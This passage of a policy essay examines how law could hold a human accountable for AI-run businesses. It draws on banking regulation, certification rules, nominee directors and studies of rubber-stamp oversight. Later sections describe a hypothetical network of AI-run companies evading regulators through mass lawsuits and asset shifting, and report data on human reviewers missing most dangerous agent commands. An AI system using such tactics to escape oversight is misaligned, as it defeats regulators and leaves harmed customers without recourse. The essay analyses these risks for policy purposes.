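A later case is closer to an AI-run business. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts properly. The bank's technology chief, Carlos Abarca, had relied on a supplier's assurances that it was ready without enough evidence to support them. In 2023 the PRA fined him £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to manage the supplier. It expected him to question the people who said the software would work, though not to write it or find every fault in it himself. The wholesaler's director could make the same mistake by accepting a developer's word that its purchasing agent was reliable.

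Five years passed between the failure and the fine, even though TSB is a large bank with many people who could give evidence about what Abarca had known. The case also shows that the duty can influence managers even if regulators rarely punish them, because a banker who loses a regulator's trust may never hold a senior post in the industry again. A stranger paid $5,000 a year to sign a wholesaler's forms has no such career to protect.

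### Why the government is loosening the rules

The regime has also produced a lot of paperwork. HM Treasury began consulting on changes in July 2025, after the Chancellor praised the regime's effect on standards but acknowledged its costs. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out the resulting plan to halve the burden on firms while keeping individuals accountable.

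The government intends to remove the annual certification of less senior staff from statute and let the regulators design a lighter replacement. It would also remove the detailed statutory rules on statements of responsibilities. Firms could appoint some senior managers after their own checks and simply notify the regulator. Most of these changes need an act of Parliament, although the FCA and PRA published a first set of rule changes in April 2026.

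Several respondents to the consultation called the certificate a formality that added little to what firms already recorded. Large firms were carrying out thousands of assessments a year. This looks like decoupling, but most of the 58 responses came from financial firms and their trade bodies, which would save money if the certificates were abolished. A minority warned that abolition could weaken accountability below the top level and make standards uneven, especially at small firms.

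The firms' complaints are some evidence that personal liability worries people. Several reported that the regime deterred foreign candidates, particularly Americans, from taking senior posts in Britain. This is also self-reported, but a firm is unlikely to say it to please its regulator. Whether the effect is good depends on whether the regime puts off careless candidates or careful ones who do not want to answer for a business they cannot fully control.

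### Senior managers and AI

The regime already applies when a bank uses AI, because a senior manager is responsible for a part of the business however the work gets done. British politicians and regulators have been arguing about what "reasonable steps" means in that case. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for waiting to see what would happen. BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say* reports that the committee wanted tests of how firms would cope with market shocks set off by automated systems. Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* says it also asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how much assurance senior managers need before they use AI that could cause harm.

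In its reply, the FCA cited a 2024 update explaining how the regime applies to AI, and a review it had commissioned from Sheldon Mills, one of its senior officials (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026).

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), published in July, describes five roles that a person might have alongside an AI system. An operator uses it as a tool, a collaborator works with it, and someone who treats it as a consultant hears its recommendation and then decides. An approver authorises actions that the AI has prepared. An observer sets limits, lets the AI act and monitors the results. The review concludes that the accountability regime works well for the first three roles and is harder to apply to approvers. It is hardest to apply to observers, because managers will struggle to produce evidence of meaningful control.

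The wholesaler's owner looks at the bank balance only once a month, which is barely enough to count as an observer. A bank using a similar system could still easily name the senior manager responsible for it. But the manager would find it much harder to prove that they took reasonable steps if the model had changed since they tested it, or if the error began in another company's software.

No firm that responded to Mills wanted to abandon the principle that senior managers are accountable, but many wanted clearer guidance on reasonable steps. Mills recommends that firms keep testing AI systems after they go into use, detect when a system goes outside its expected limits, and have a process for responding when that happens. At the wholesaler, the system might issue an automatic warning if the purchasing agent orders ten times the usual number of cups, and require a director to respond before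 the order goes out.

Mills also argues that personal accountability could matter more if firms race to adopt AI, because it discourages them from treating fines as a cost of growth. Hoel and Aguirre use much the same argument for requiring a human in every company. The argument is plausible, but the review does not measure the effect. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, expected the regime to stay the same and the FCA to publish examples of good and poor practice later in 2026. The examples would help careful managers, though others might treat them only as a list of documents to produce.

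### American executives who sign the accounts

The United States tried a narrower form of personal accountability after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and finance chief of every listed company to certify its quarterly and annual reports. They must state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have evaluated them. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the violation is wilful.

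In the summer of 2002, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered executives of more than 900 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent accounts, which gave researchers an early chance to study certification. If investors found the oath informative, share prices should have moved when executives took it. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2006), in *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers*, found that certifying firms gained value and that the gap between buying and selling prices for their shares narrowed, a sign that traders felt better informed. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found that investors hardly reacted to the same order. Investors may have already known which companies to distrust.

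Studies of company accounts measure executives' conduct more directly than share prices, which reflect what investors believed. *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?* (Lobo and Zhou, 2006) found that companies became more cautious after the law, recognising losses faster than gains and making less use of accounting judgements that raise reported profit. One would expect this from executives who were afraid to sign the accounts.

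*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that after 2002 companies manipulated profits less through accounting estimates but more through business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Certified accounts can describe those decisions accurately. At the wholesaler, a director who must certify the accounts might stop the agents from recording January's sales in December. The agents could still meet the December target by selling cups at a loss, and the director could honestly certify the accounts that recorded those sales.

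Neither study separates the effect of the signature from the effects of other changes. The same act created a new regulator for auditors and required companies to report on their internal controls, and Enron's collapse had frightened boards and auditors before the act passed. The certification rule also covered every listed company at nearly the same time, so researchers have no similar listed companies without the rule to use as a comparison.

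Criminal convictions for false certification have been rare, and the first prosecution of a chief executive failed. HealthSouth, a hospital company in Alabama, had overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion. All five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to crimes connected with the fraud, and several testified that the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, had known. Scrushy's lawyers blamed his subordinates, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count. Four years later a judge in a civil case, which requires weaker proof, ordered him to pay shareholders about $2.9 billion.

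The SEC has found it easier to recover pay. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the act lets the SEC make the chief executive and finance chief return bonuses and profits from selling shares, even if the misconduct was someone else's. In 2011 Maynard Jenkins, the former head of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed to return $2.8 million, though the SEC had not accused him of taking part in the fraud. Under a similar rule for AI-run businesses, regulators would not have to prove what a director knew about the agents. But a hired director would have little to return, so the law would also have to name the owner to recover the owner's profits.

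### Managers convicted of violations they could have prevented

Acme's president was convicted over rodents in its warehouses under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which does not require proof that a manager knew of the violation. The Supreme Court established the basis for the doctrine in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), when it upheld the conviction of the head of a drug company that had shipped mislabelled and substandard medicines. The Court acknowledged that this could be hard on managers, but thought it better to put the risk on someone who could at least find out about the danger than on customers who could not.

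Acme's president paid $250, but more recent penalties have been heavier. In 2007 three executives of Purdue Frederick, which sold the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty as responsible officers to misbranding the drug and paid $34.5 million between them. In 2010 eggs from Quality Egg, an Iowa producer, caused a salmonella outbreak with nearly 2,000 reported illnesses. Its owner, Jack DeCoster, and his son Peter, who helped run it, pleaded guilty. Prosecutors accepted that neither man had known the eggs were contaminated, but a court sentenced each to three months in prison, and an appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016.

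The doctrine is attractive for AI-run businesses because it bases liability on power over the operation. The DeCosters could not escape liability by pointing to the workers who ran the barns, nor could the wholesaler's owner by pointing to the purchasing agent. But the doctrine mainly covers food, drugs and some environmental offences, where a violation can injure many people who have no way of protecting themselves. Overcharging a café for napkins does not pose that kind of danger. To extend the doctrine to commercial mistakes, a legislature would have to decide whether it wanted to imprison people for mistakes they had not known about.

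It would also have to rely largely on theory. The cases show that courts will punish managers who failed to prevent harm, but not whether other egg producers cleaned their barns afterward. The doctrine's effect on ordinary managers is hard to measure because prosecutors seldom use it, and choose serious cases when they do.

### Giving someone the job of changing a workplace

The best measurements come from employment, and they cover people who were responsible for achieving a goal but faced little threat of personal punishment. *Best Practices or Best Guesses* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) compared seven methods that American employers had used to get more women and black people into management. It combined interviews about the history of each workplace's programmes with the staffing figures each had filed with the federal government. The final sample covered 708 private workplaces between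 1971 and 2002.

Three of the measures made someone responsible. Under an affirmative action plan, the employer set yearly goals and usually put an officer in charge of them. Other employers appointed full-time diversity staff or a committee drawn from several departments. The remaining four measures were training, feedback on managers' diversity records, networking groups and mentoring. The table shows how the odds that a manager belonged to each group changed after an employer adopted each measure. A dash means no statistically clear change.

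| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | – | +4% |
| Mentoring | – | +24% | – |
| Networking | +8% | – | −9% |
| Feedback to managers | +6% | – | −8% |
| Diversity training | – | −7% | – |

Only the committees and full-time staff helped all three groups. The gains were modest in absolute terms. In the average workplace that set up a committee, white women rose from 23 to about 26 per cent of managers, and black women from 1.4 to 1.8 per cent. Some of the weaker measures worked better where the employer had also made someone responsible. For example, training did more for white women and mentoring did more for black women.

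The study compared each workplace with itself over time, so permanently better attitudes at some employers can't explain the results. It also adjusted for national trends, changes in the local workforce and special recruitment efforts. It could not rule out that employers appointed diversity managers when they had decided to change, and would have promoted more women anyway. Even so, this is stronger evidence than a survey in which managers describe their own improvement. The results are also more hopeful than those of Edelman and Petterson, who found that equal opportunity offices had no direct effect. The difference may be that this study followed employers for three decades instead of five years.

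Kalev and colleagues explain the results by arguing that managers with other goals, such as a sales target, lose sight of diversity, while a specialist with no other job does not. Federal rules also required the affirmative action officer to have authority, resources and access to top management. The study did not measure how much authority each officer had, so it cannot show what happens when a firm appoints an officer without any.

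Outside pressure also mattered. Federal contractors have a legal duty to take affirmative action, but becoming a contractor did not by itself improve any group's position. After a government compliance review, the odds of being in management rose by about 8 per cent for both white women and black men. Discrimination lawsuits were followed by gains for all three groups. The duty seems to have had little effect until someone checked compliance, so a law requiring a responsible human may also achieve little if the legislature relies on forms to enforce it.

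### What a business with almost no staff would lack

Across these fields, the measured gains are clearest where someone had the time and standing to change how a firm worked and officials sometimes checked the results. The evidence that punishing individuals works is weaker. The threat of punishment probably makes executives more careful about what they sign and check, but they may respond by changing the paperwork or moving the problem to something they don't have to certify.

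A business with almost no staff could give its accountable human plenty of authority. Unlike a diversity manager, the wholesaler's owner doesn't need to persuade department heads, and can change any price or stop any agent. It would be much harder to give that person enough resources. A bank's finance chief has accountants, auditors and risk managers who find problems and report them to the right office. The wholesaler's director would have only the agents' reports, and would need to pay an outside accountant or engineer to check them. A legislature could require the business to buy that help, but the cost would burden small firms most.

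The usual sanctions would also be much less effective. British banks can withhold a senior manager's deferred bonus, and the manager's next employer has to ask for a reference. A director who works for one small wholesaler may have no bonus and may not intend to work in the trade again. An owner has more to lose, so to have a similar effect, a law would have to hold the owner responsible or require the director to put up money in advance.

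Colleagues who can report wrongdoing may be the hardest thing to replace. The HealthSouth case depended on finance staff who confessed and testified, and regulators learn about many failures from employee complaints. If the wholesaler's agents cheat its suppliers, no colleague will be there to notice and tell the authorities. Investigators would have only the account of the person under investigation and the agents' logs, if the owner had kept them.

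## Hired names and copied companies

A business with no human employees has nobody to report wrongdoing or notice that its director does nothing. The cup wholesaler's owner could pay a stranger to be director in name only, a service people have sold for decades. The owner could also run the business through so many companies that it would hardly matter if the authorities closed one.

### Directors for hire

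A nominee is someone who lends their name to a company role and leaves the decisions to someone else. Many of Britain's best-known nominee directors came from Sark, a tiny Channel Island. In 1999 the British government asked a court to disqualify one islander, Philip Croshaw, who was signing company documents thousands of times. The judge said the court would not tolerate someone who takes on so many directorships and then "totally abrogates responsibility". A minister announced that the courts had effectively outlawed the trade.

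They had not. Center for Public Integrity's *Secrecy for Sale* (2012) reports that an investigation by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), the *Guardian* and the BBC found 28 nominee directors fronting more than 21,500 companies, or about 768 each. A director who worked 2,000 hours a year could give each company just over two and a half hours. ICIJ's *‘Fatal Blow’ Against Sham Corporate Directors Not So Fatal After All* describes how the Sark group had scattered to places such as Cyprus, Dubai, Mauritius and Nevis, and says the UK government never policed them there. Local legislation in the Channel Islands seems to have driven directors abroad too. Guernsey Press' *Half-brother of Olympic gold medallist accused of being 'sham director'* (2012) repeats the *Guardian*'s claim that former islanders carried on abroad after the legislation was introduced.

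One nominee director, on Nevis, was listed as a director of more than 1,200 companies, and ICIJ found that a courier had been bringing her batches of company papers for years. Real owners used private documents to control such directors. According to press text archived by News Sniffer, these included a secret general power of attorney, which handed control back to the real owner, and a signed but undated resignation letter. If trouble came, someone could backdate the letter to before the trouble started.

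Some nominees reject this description. A lawyer for Jesse Hester, who ran a nominee business from Mauritius, told ICIJ that Hester was a genuine director who could resign, enter into contracts and refuse to sign documents. ICIJ accepted that the business was legal, and nominees say they protect the privacy of honest owners. But over the years, eight people associated with Hester's firm shared more than 5,000 directorships, and a right to refuse means little at that scale.

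A more recent fraud is closer to what an AI-run business might do, because it used a different person for each company. It involves umbrella companies, which employ temporary workers on behalf of recruitment agencies. According to *Mini umbrella company fraud*, guidance from the British tax authority HMRC, organised crime groups split one such company into many, each with only a few workers. Each company then claims tax relief meant for small businesses, or closes without paying what it owes. *Thousands of mini umbrella companies abusing tax system* (Faragher, 2021) reports a BBC finding that about 48,000 of these companies had appeared in five years, and that more than 40,000 people in the Philippines had agreed to front them.

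Tax Policy Associates, a British non-profit that investigates tax abuse, examined one scheme that used 10,000 companies and 10,000 Filipino directors to claim at least £50 million in tax incentives. Each director received £150 a year, so all 10,000 would have cost £1.5 million a year, a small fraction of the money claimed. They nominally managed their companies through a website that prompted them to click an "authorise" button whenever the organisers wanted something done.

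The wholesaler could copy this arrangement with very little work. Its purchasing agent would send the stranger a button to click, and another agent would write the minutes of a board meeting at which the stranger asked sensible questions. A court would also find it harder to hold anyone other than the stranger liable. In Britain, someone whose instructions the directors usually follow is a "shadow director" and can be liable much as they are, but a shadow director must be a person. An owner who had told the stranger to approve whatever the agents proposed could qualify. If two companies owned each other and no human had given that instruction, a court looking for a shadow director might find only another company.

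### Renting a contractor's licence

Some American builders get around licensing rules even when the licence requires an examination. Many states license a construction firm only if a qualified individual takes responsibility for its work. Some of these people rent out their qualification for a fee and never visit the building sites.

California tries to prevent this with almost every measure a legislature might use for AI-run businesses. The qualifying individual must directly supervise and control the firm's construction work. An employee who holds the role must work for the firm for at least 32 hours a week, or 80 per cent of its operating hours if that is less. Nobody may fill the role for more than three firms in a year, and those firms must have ties such as shared ownership. Breaking the rules can mean up to six months in jail and a fine of $3,000 to $5,000.

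The minimum hours apply to a qualifier who is an employee of the firm but not to one who is an officer, so a firm that wants an absent qualifier can make that person an officer. Officers still have to supervise, but that duty cannot be enforced unless someone discovers the failure. Customers may also be unable to make them pay damages. In *Murthy v. N. Sinha Corp.* (1994), the Florida Supreme Court held that the state's licensing statute did not let a customer sue a firm's qualifier for failing to supervise.

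The wholesaler would be harder to police than a builder. An inspector at a building site can ask the workers when they last saw the qualifier, but the wholesaler has no site or workers. A stranger could also spend 32 hours a week in its office without doing any work.

### Checking who the director is

Britain has made the largest recent attempt to clean up a register of directors. Since 18 November 2025, new directors have had to prove their identity before taking up a post, and existing ones had to do so over the following year. Companies House, the registrar, reports in *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) that after a year around 90 per cent of live companies had complied, and that the checks had covered more than 12 million appointments and led to over 75,000 corrections of personal data. Another 11.4 per cent of companies were on a route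 to compliance or enforcement in November, according to Salvador's *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (2026).

These are good results against invented directors and stolen identities. They are weak evidence about hired directors, because a stranger with a valid passport who is paid £150 a year to click a button counts as a success. Tax Policy Associates' *Companies House is a giant fraud robot* (2023) listed hired directors among the weaknesses the reform would leave open. The same group's *How criminals use “muppets” to commit corporate fraud* (2025) predicted that fraudsters who could no longer register fake people would recruit more real ones, often through Facebook. The registrar's first-year figures cannot confirm or refute this prediction.

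The first prosecutions by the Insolvency Service, the agency that pursues directors for misconduct, show that the law tests whether directors have verified their identities. The agency's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) reports that a London court convicted three directors in September 2026 and fined them between £80 and £307, plus costs. One had taken part in board decisions and signed the accounts without verifying her identity. Another had verified his own but let her carry on. The court therefore punished someone who seems to have done a director's work, and a hired name who completed the verification would pass the same test without doing any of that work.

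Identity checks could still help indirectly. Unlike an invented person, a verified stranger is someone investigators can find and question. Verification also lets a registrar count how many posts each person holds. Without it, one person could evade a limit on posts by registering under twenty names.

Identifying the person responsible is less useful if they live where penalties are hard to enforce. Tax Policy Associates found that 900,000 UK companies have no director in the UK, and that these companies are 17 times more likely than others to show signs of fraud. Having a director abroad does not make a company fraudulent, but fraudsters have a reason to want one, since Tax Policy Associates (2025) points out that such directors are likely to ignore fines and in practice cannot be prosecuted. Australia, Canada and Singapore require at least one local director.

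Such a rule would put the wholesaler's director within reach of a court, but it could also create work for local nominees. This seems to have happened in the umbrella company fraud. Comsure's *Muppet Directors Involved in “Mini Umbrella Company” Fraud*, which reposts an investigation by Tax Policy Associates, says HMRC first responded by limiting the tax incentives to companies with UK directors. The organisers then hired people in Britain as directors. HMRC now warns that a foreign director may soon replace a temporary UK one, so if officials check only when a company forms, the rule may not keep even a nominal local director in place for long.

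### Which measures would expose a hired name

Limits on how many posts one person can hold work best against the Sark model. India's Companies Act of 2013, for example, lets one person hold at most 20 directorships. If all 28 nominees in the 2012 investigation had kept to that limit, they could have fronted 560 companies instead of 21,500. But even a limit of one post per person would not have stopped the scheme that hired 10,000 directors for 10,000 companies.

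Disqualification comes after someone has exposed the nominee. Croshaw lost his position this way, and the prospect would worry a professional who wanted to hold other directorships. It may not deter a stranger recruited on Facebook who never planned to be a director again, and the owner could replace that person the same day.

Personal liability is more promising because it might change what the stranger does on accepting the post. British company law already voids any agreement that excuses a director from liability to the company for negligence or breach of duty, so the wholesaler could not promise the stranger that nothing would be their fault. The undated resignation letter would not cancel liability for what the stranger had already done. However, the claim belongs to the company, which the owner controls, so usually nobody would bring it until the company failed and a liquidator took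 over. The owner could also personally promise to reimburse the stranger, since the ban covers only promises by the company and its affiliates. A legislature could give injured customers their own claim and void the owner's promise too. People with savings would then charge much more for their names, making it easier for inspections to persuade the owner to appoint a real director, though people with nothing to lose might still charge very little.

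| Measure | A nominee with 1,000 companies | A stranger paid to front one AI-run wholesaler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity check | Passes, but the registrar can count the posts | Passes |
| Limit on posts | Has to give up most of them | No effect |
| Minimum weekly hours | Cannot meet them | Can sit idle or sign a false timesheet |
| Disqualification | Loses a livelihood, at least in one country | Loses a small fee, and the owner hires someone else |
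| Liability that no contract can remove | Faces claims from many companies | Charges more, or asks to see the logs |
| Surprise test of knowledge and control | Fails | Probably fails |

Only the last measure, in which an inspector asks the director to explain an order and halt the agents, would directly expose the wholesaler's hired name. The stranger could learn in advance which button halts the agents, but preparing to explain any one of several thousand orders would be much harder, unless an agent supplied the answers. The inspector should therefore pick the order at random and ask about it in person, away from a screen.

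### Thousands of companies that defend one another

If the inspector exposes the stranger and the state closes the wholesaler, the same agents could be selling the same cups under another company's name within hours. Hoel and Aguirre fear this on a much larger scale. In their scenario, as Markovic summarises it, thousands of AI-run companies register in the Marshall Islands and trade in the United States or the European Union. When regulators pursue one company, the group files court challenges all at once. It moves any assets the regulators could reach to sister companies and forms new companies to hold them.

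Markovic compares this to a Sybil attack, in which one person defeats a computer network's rules by pretending to be many users. The companies in the scenario would be real legal persons, so each could demand its own hearing. Yampolskiy (2018) had already warned in *Human Indignity* that artificial entities might engage in "legal system hacking".

The scenario weakens the reassuring point in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that governments can dissolve the corporations they create. Dissolving a company lawfully takes time, while forming a replacement can take a day. Suppose each case costs a regulator $20,000 and each new company costs the group $500. Closing 1,000 companies would cost the regulator $20 million, and replacing them would cost the group $500,000. Even if AI cut the regulator's costs by 90 per cent, the regulator would still spend four times as much as the group.

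The court challenges are the least convincing part of the scenario, at least in the United States. Companies there generally cannot appear in federal court without a licensed lawyer, and a judge can penalise a lawyer who files baseless claims. Thousands of simultaneous suits would therefore need human lawyers willing to sign them. AI agents can draft the papers cheaply, so a few lawyers might sign many suits, but they would risk their careers. The companies would also need banks, which have to identify their customers.

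People already run parts of this scheme with little help from AI. Hull, an anthropologist, describes how corporations multiply through legally independent subsidiaries that they control. Most do this for ordinary reasons, such as keeping a risky mine from bankrupting a safe one. In patent litigation, Masnick (2026) reports, companies connected to the patent owner Leigh Rothschild have been involved in more than 1,300 lawsuits. A critic quoted by Masnick describes the method as forming a company that holds a single patent, suing many businesses and offering to settle for less than the cost of an initial defence, usually around $50,000. A business that wins against such a company may find little to collect besides the patent.

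The UK requires every company to have a human director, but the umbrella companies, which are short-lived by design, are still replaced at scale when they close. HMRC has deregistered tens of thousands. In July 2025 a tribunal found the model fraudulent in one case and upheld HMRC's power to deregister such companies. Two months later, HMRC was still writing to agencies asking them to look for these companies and remove them, according to ICAEW's *Review supply chains for mini umbrella companies, says HMRC* (2025).

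### Making copies less useful

A limit on posts would at least force the group to find more people. With five posts each, 1,000 companies would need 200 accountable humans. Experience in the Philippines suggests that the group could afford the fees, but it would find secrecy harder to maintain, since any of the 200 might talk to a journalist or a prosecutor. The limit would have to cover every company that traded in a country, including those registered in the Marshall Islands, or the group would register its companies somewhere that didn't count posts. It would also need an exception for ordinary corporations that appoint the same few directors to dozens of subsidiaries.

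Joint liability would remove much of the reason for splitting up. Suppose the wholesaler becomes 40 companies with $10,000 each, and a customer burned by soup wins a $300,000 judgment against one of them. Today the customer might collect only $10,000. Courts can reverse transfers that a company makes to cheat its creditors, but the customer would have to trace each one, and the agents could move the money again. If all 40 companies were liable for the debt, the customer could collect in full no matter which of them held the money.

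American pension law already has a rule of this kind. When an employer leaves certain shared pension plans without paying its part of the shortfall, businesses under common control with it can be liable for the whole debt. But common control is difficult to apply to companies run by agents. If using the same software made companies related, two honest wholesalers that rented the same purchasing agent would be liable for each other's debts. If only human owners counted, companies that owned each other in a circle would escape liability. A better test might depend on who can instruct the agents and where the profits go, and treat a closed circle of companies as one business.

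Even then, a regulator has to find the sister companies. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post on the reasoning behind the algorithmic corporation, points out that AI agents need resources, especially computing power, whatever their goals. A group can transfer a contract to a new company in seconds, but if 40 companies pay for the same servers and store cups in the same warehouse, investigators can use those records to connect them.

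Britain has tried making established firms responsible for the networks they deal with. HMRC can refuse to refund VAT to a business that knew or should have known of fraud in its supply chain, and in July 2025 the government published draft legislation to make recruitment agencies responsible for income tax on umbrella workers' pay from April 2026. An agency has an office and regular clients, so it cannot vanish as easily as a company with three workers. In the wholesaler's case, a similar rule would make a warehouse or online marketplace bear some of the loss if it kept serving the replacement companies after a warning. The warehouse would then have a reason to ask who was behind a new customer with the old one's stock, but it might also turn away honest newcomers that looked similar.

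Higher formation costs are simpler, but they fall on everyone who starts a company. If a replacement company lets the group keep $20,000 it would otherwise lose, a $500 fee will not stop it, and a $25,000 fee would stop many honest people from starting a business. A fee that rose with each company under the same control would spare first-time founders, but it would depend on the same difficult test of control. A waiting period would slow a group that formed companies only when pursued, but a careful group would form them in advance and keep them unused until needed.

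Tax Policy Associates pointed regulators to an easier fix when it criticised Britain's "dissolve within a year" loophole. A company that closes that quickly never has to file accounts, so a network of short-lived companies can trade for years without publishing any. A legislature could require every AI-run company to file final accounts and a signed statement of where its assets went before dissolving, and keep its accountable human liable until both were filed. This would not stop a network from abandoning its companies without dissolving them, but the people who had lent their names would still be on the register and would have a personal reason to say who had paid them.

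## Whether one person can direct a business that acts at machine speed

Hired names and copied companies are problems only when an owner wants to avoid having a real director. Suppose the cup wholesaler's owner wants a real one and appoints someone who spent twenty years buying supplies for a restaurant chain. The new director can read every log, has the password that stops the agents, and intends to use both. The business has grown, however, and its agents now make 20,000 decisions a day, mostly about prices, stock and replies to cafés.

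### How much one person can read

If a business made 20,000 decisions a day, a director who worked eight hours and looked at every decision would have 1.44 seconds for each. In that time, the director could see that an order was for napkins but couldn't find out whether the wholesaler needed any.

The director could read a random sample instead. Reading 200 decisions would leave more than two minutes for each but cover only 1 per cent of the day's total. If ten of the 20,000 decisions are harmful, each has a 99 per cent chance of being left out of the sample, and the chance that all ten are left out is about 90 per cent (0.99 to the tenth power). The table shows what happens if the director reads more decisions in the same eight hours.

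| Decisions read | Time for each | Chance of seeing at least one of ten harmful decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 144 seconds | 10% |
| 1,340 | 21 seconds | 50% |
| 5,200 | 5.5 seconds | 95% |
| 20,000 | 1.44 seconds | 100% |

Sampling is much better at catching recurring mistakes than isolated ones. If the pricing agent misapplies a discount 400 times a day, a sample of 200 has a 98 per cent chance of including at least one case. The director would probably discover a repeated error like this within a day or two, but could easily miss a single ruinous contract. The director could also see a harmful decision and fail to recognise it, especially with only a few seconds to review it.

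### What happened when people signed at such speeds

In 2010 employees of several American mortgage companies admitted under oath that they had signed thousands of foreclosure documents without checking them, a practice that became known as robo-signing. Many of the documents were affidavits, in which the signer swore to facts that entitled a lender to take someone's home. In testimony collected by the non-profit news organisation ProPublica, Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage said he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, and possibly as many as 10,000. At 10,000 a month, he would have had about a minute for each, even if he did nothing else at work. Neither he nor his team verified what the affidavits said.

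Erica Johnson-Seck of OneWest Bank spent "not more than 30 seconds" on each document and relied on an outside contractor to check the facts. A Chase employee said she lacked personal knowledge of what she signed, but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge".

GMAC's parent company, Ally Financial, halted evictions in 23 states, according to ABA Journal's *Ally Employee’s Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges*. The attorneys general of all 50 states began a joint investigation, and federal authorities opened at least five more. GMAC stressed in an announcement, reprinted in National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer* (2010), that it had permanently modified more than 220,000 loans since 2008 and foreclosed only after many months of missed payments. Banks promised to correct their procedures but maintained that they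 had evicted nobody wrongly, and some resumed foreclosures within weeks. They may have been right about most borrowers, but the people who signed the affidavits could not have known which cases were exceptions, and courts relied on those affidavits to identify them.

Review times at the American health insurer Cigna were even closer to the wholesaler's 1.44 seconds. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, an algorithm compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures it accepted for that diagnosis. Former employees said doctors then signed the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. One former doctor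 said it took ten seconds to submit 50. According to company records, another doctor had denied 121,000 claims in two months.

One patient, himself a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to cover the test, calling it medically unnecessary, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal against denials of this kind.

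Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had designed the system to pay routine claims faster, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so it refused nobody care. In an interview carried by OPB, the reporter Maya Miller agreed that the system approved some claims automatically, but said the 300,000 were all denials. Patients filed a class action in a federal court in Sacramento that July (Associated Press, 2023). Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* reports that state insurance commissioners and federal lawmakers had also raised concerns. Many of the denials may have been correct, but with so few appeals it would be hard for anyone outside the company to tell.

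The companies in both cases had arranged the work so that the signers could not review it, and Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards of how many cases they had cleared. Neither case therefore shows how a sincere director would act if free to organize the work. But the signing was no slower for the doctors having the right qualifications or the mortgage employees making statements under oath. If a law made the wholesaler's director sign for all 20,000 decisions, the director would have little choice but to sign without reviewing them too.

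### What people miss when they do review

A reviewer with more time can also do badly. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms that help governments make decisions, such as those that score how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Some restricted decisions that a machine makes alone, others left the final decision to a person's discretion, and the strictest required "meaningful" oversight without defining the term.

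Green found little evidence that people could do what any of these policies required. People tend to defer to automated advice (automation bias), even after being trained and told to check it. Police officers in London judged face-recognition matches correct three times as often as they really were. American judges did depart from risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores favored release. Explaining an algorithm's output sometimes made people trust its wrong answers more. Green also argued that requiring a human reviewer makes officials feel safe adopting a faulty algorithm, and that the reviewer then takes the blame for it, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

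Most of this research predates AI agents and concerns a person who considers one prediction at a time, which is easier than following four agents at work. In one exception, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their system's errors. Green proposed requiring a government agency to show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before it uses an algorithm. A licensing authority could ask the wholesaler for similar evidence, perhaps by planting twenty bad orders in a week's work and counting how many the director caught.

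Anthropic has run a test of this kind with its programming agent, Claude Code, which used to ask most users for approval before running commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests. That proves little by itself, because most of the commands were probably safe. In the test, people stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent, while an automated classifier stopped 89 per cent, according to the developer site Hyrax. People blocked about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

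Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it used the comparison to justify switching most customers to automated review. A director might also concentrate harder than a tester. But if the wholesaler's director checked a random sample of 200 decisions and recognised only 13.6 per cent of the harmful ones in it, the chance of catching any of the day's ten harmful decisions would fall from 10 per cent to just over 1 per cent.

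The classifier's success suggests that the director should let software do much of the checking. But a command that wipes a disk is easier to recognise than a bad bargain, so the classifier may not perform as well in commerce. The British AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that the most advanced AI models are getting harder to monitor.

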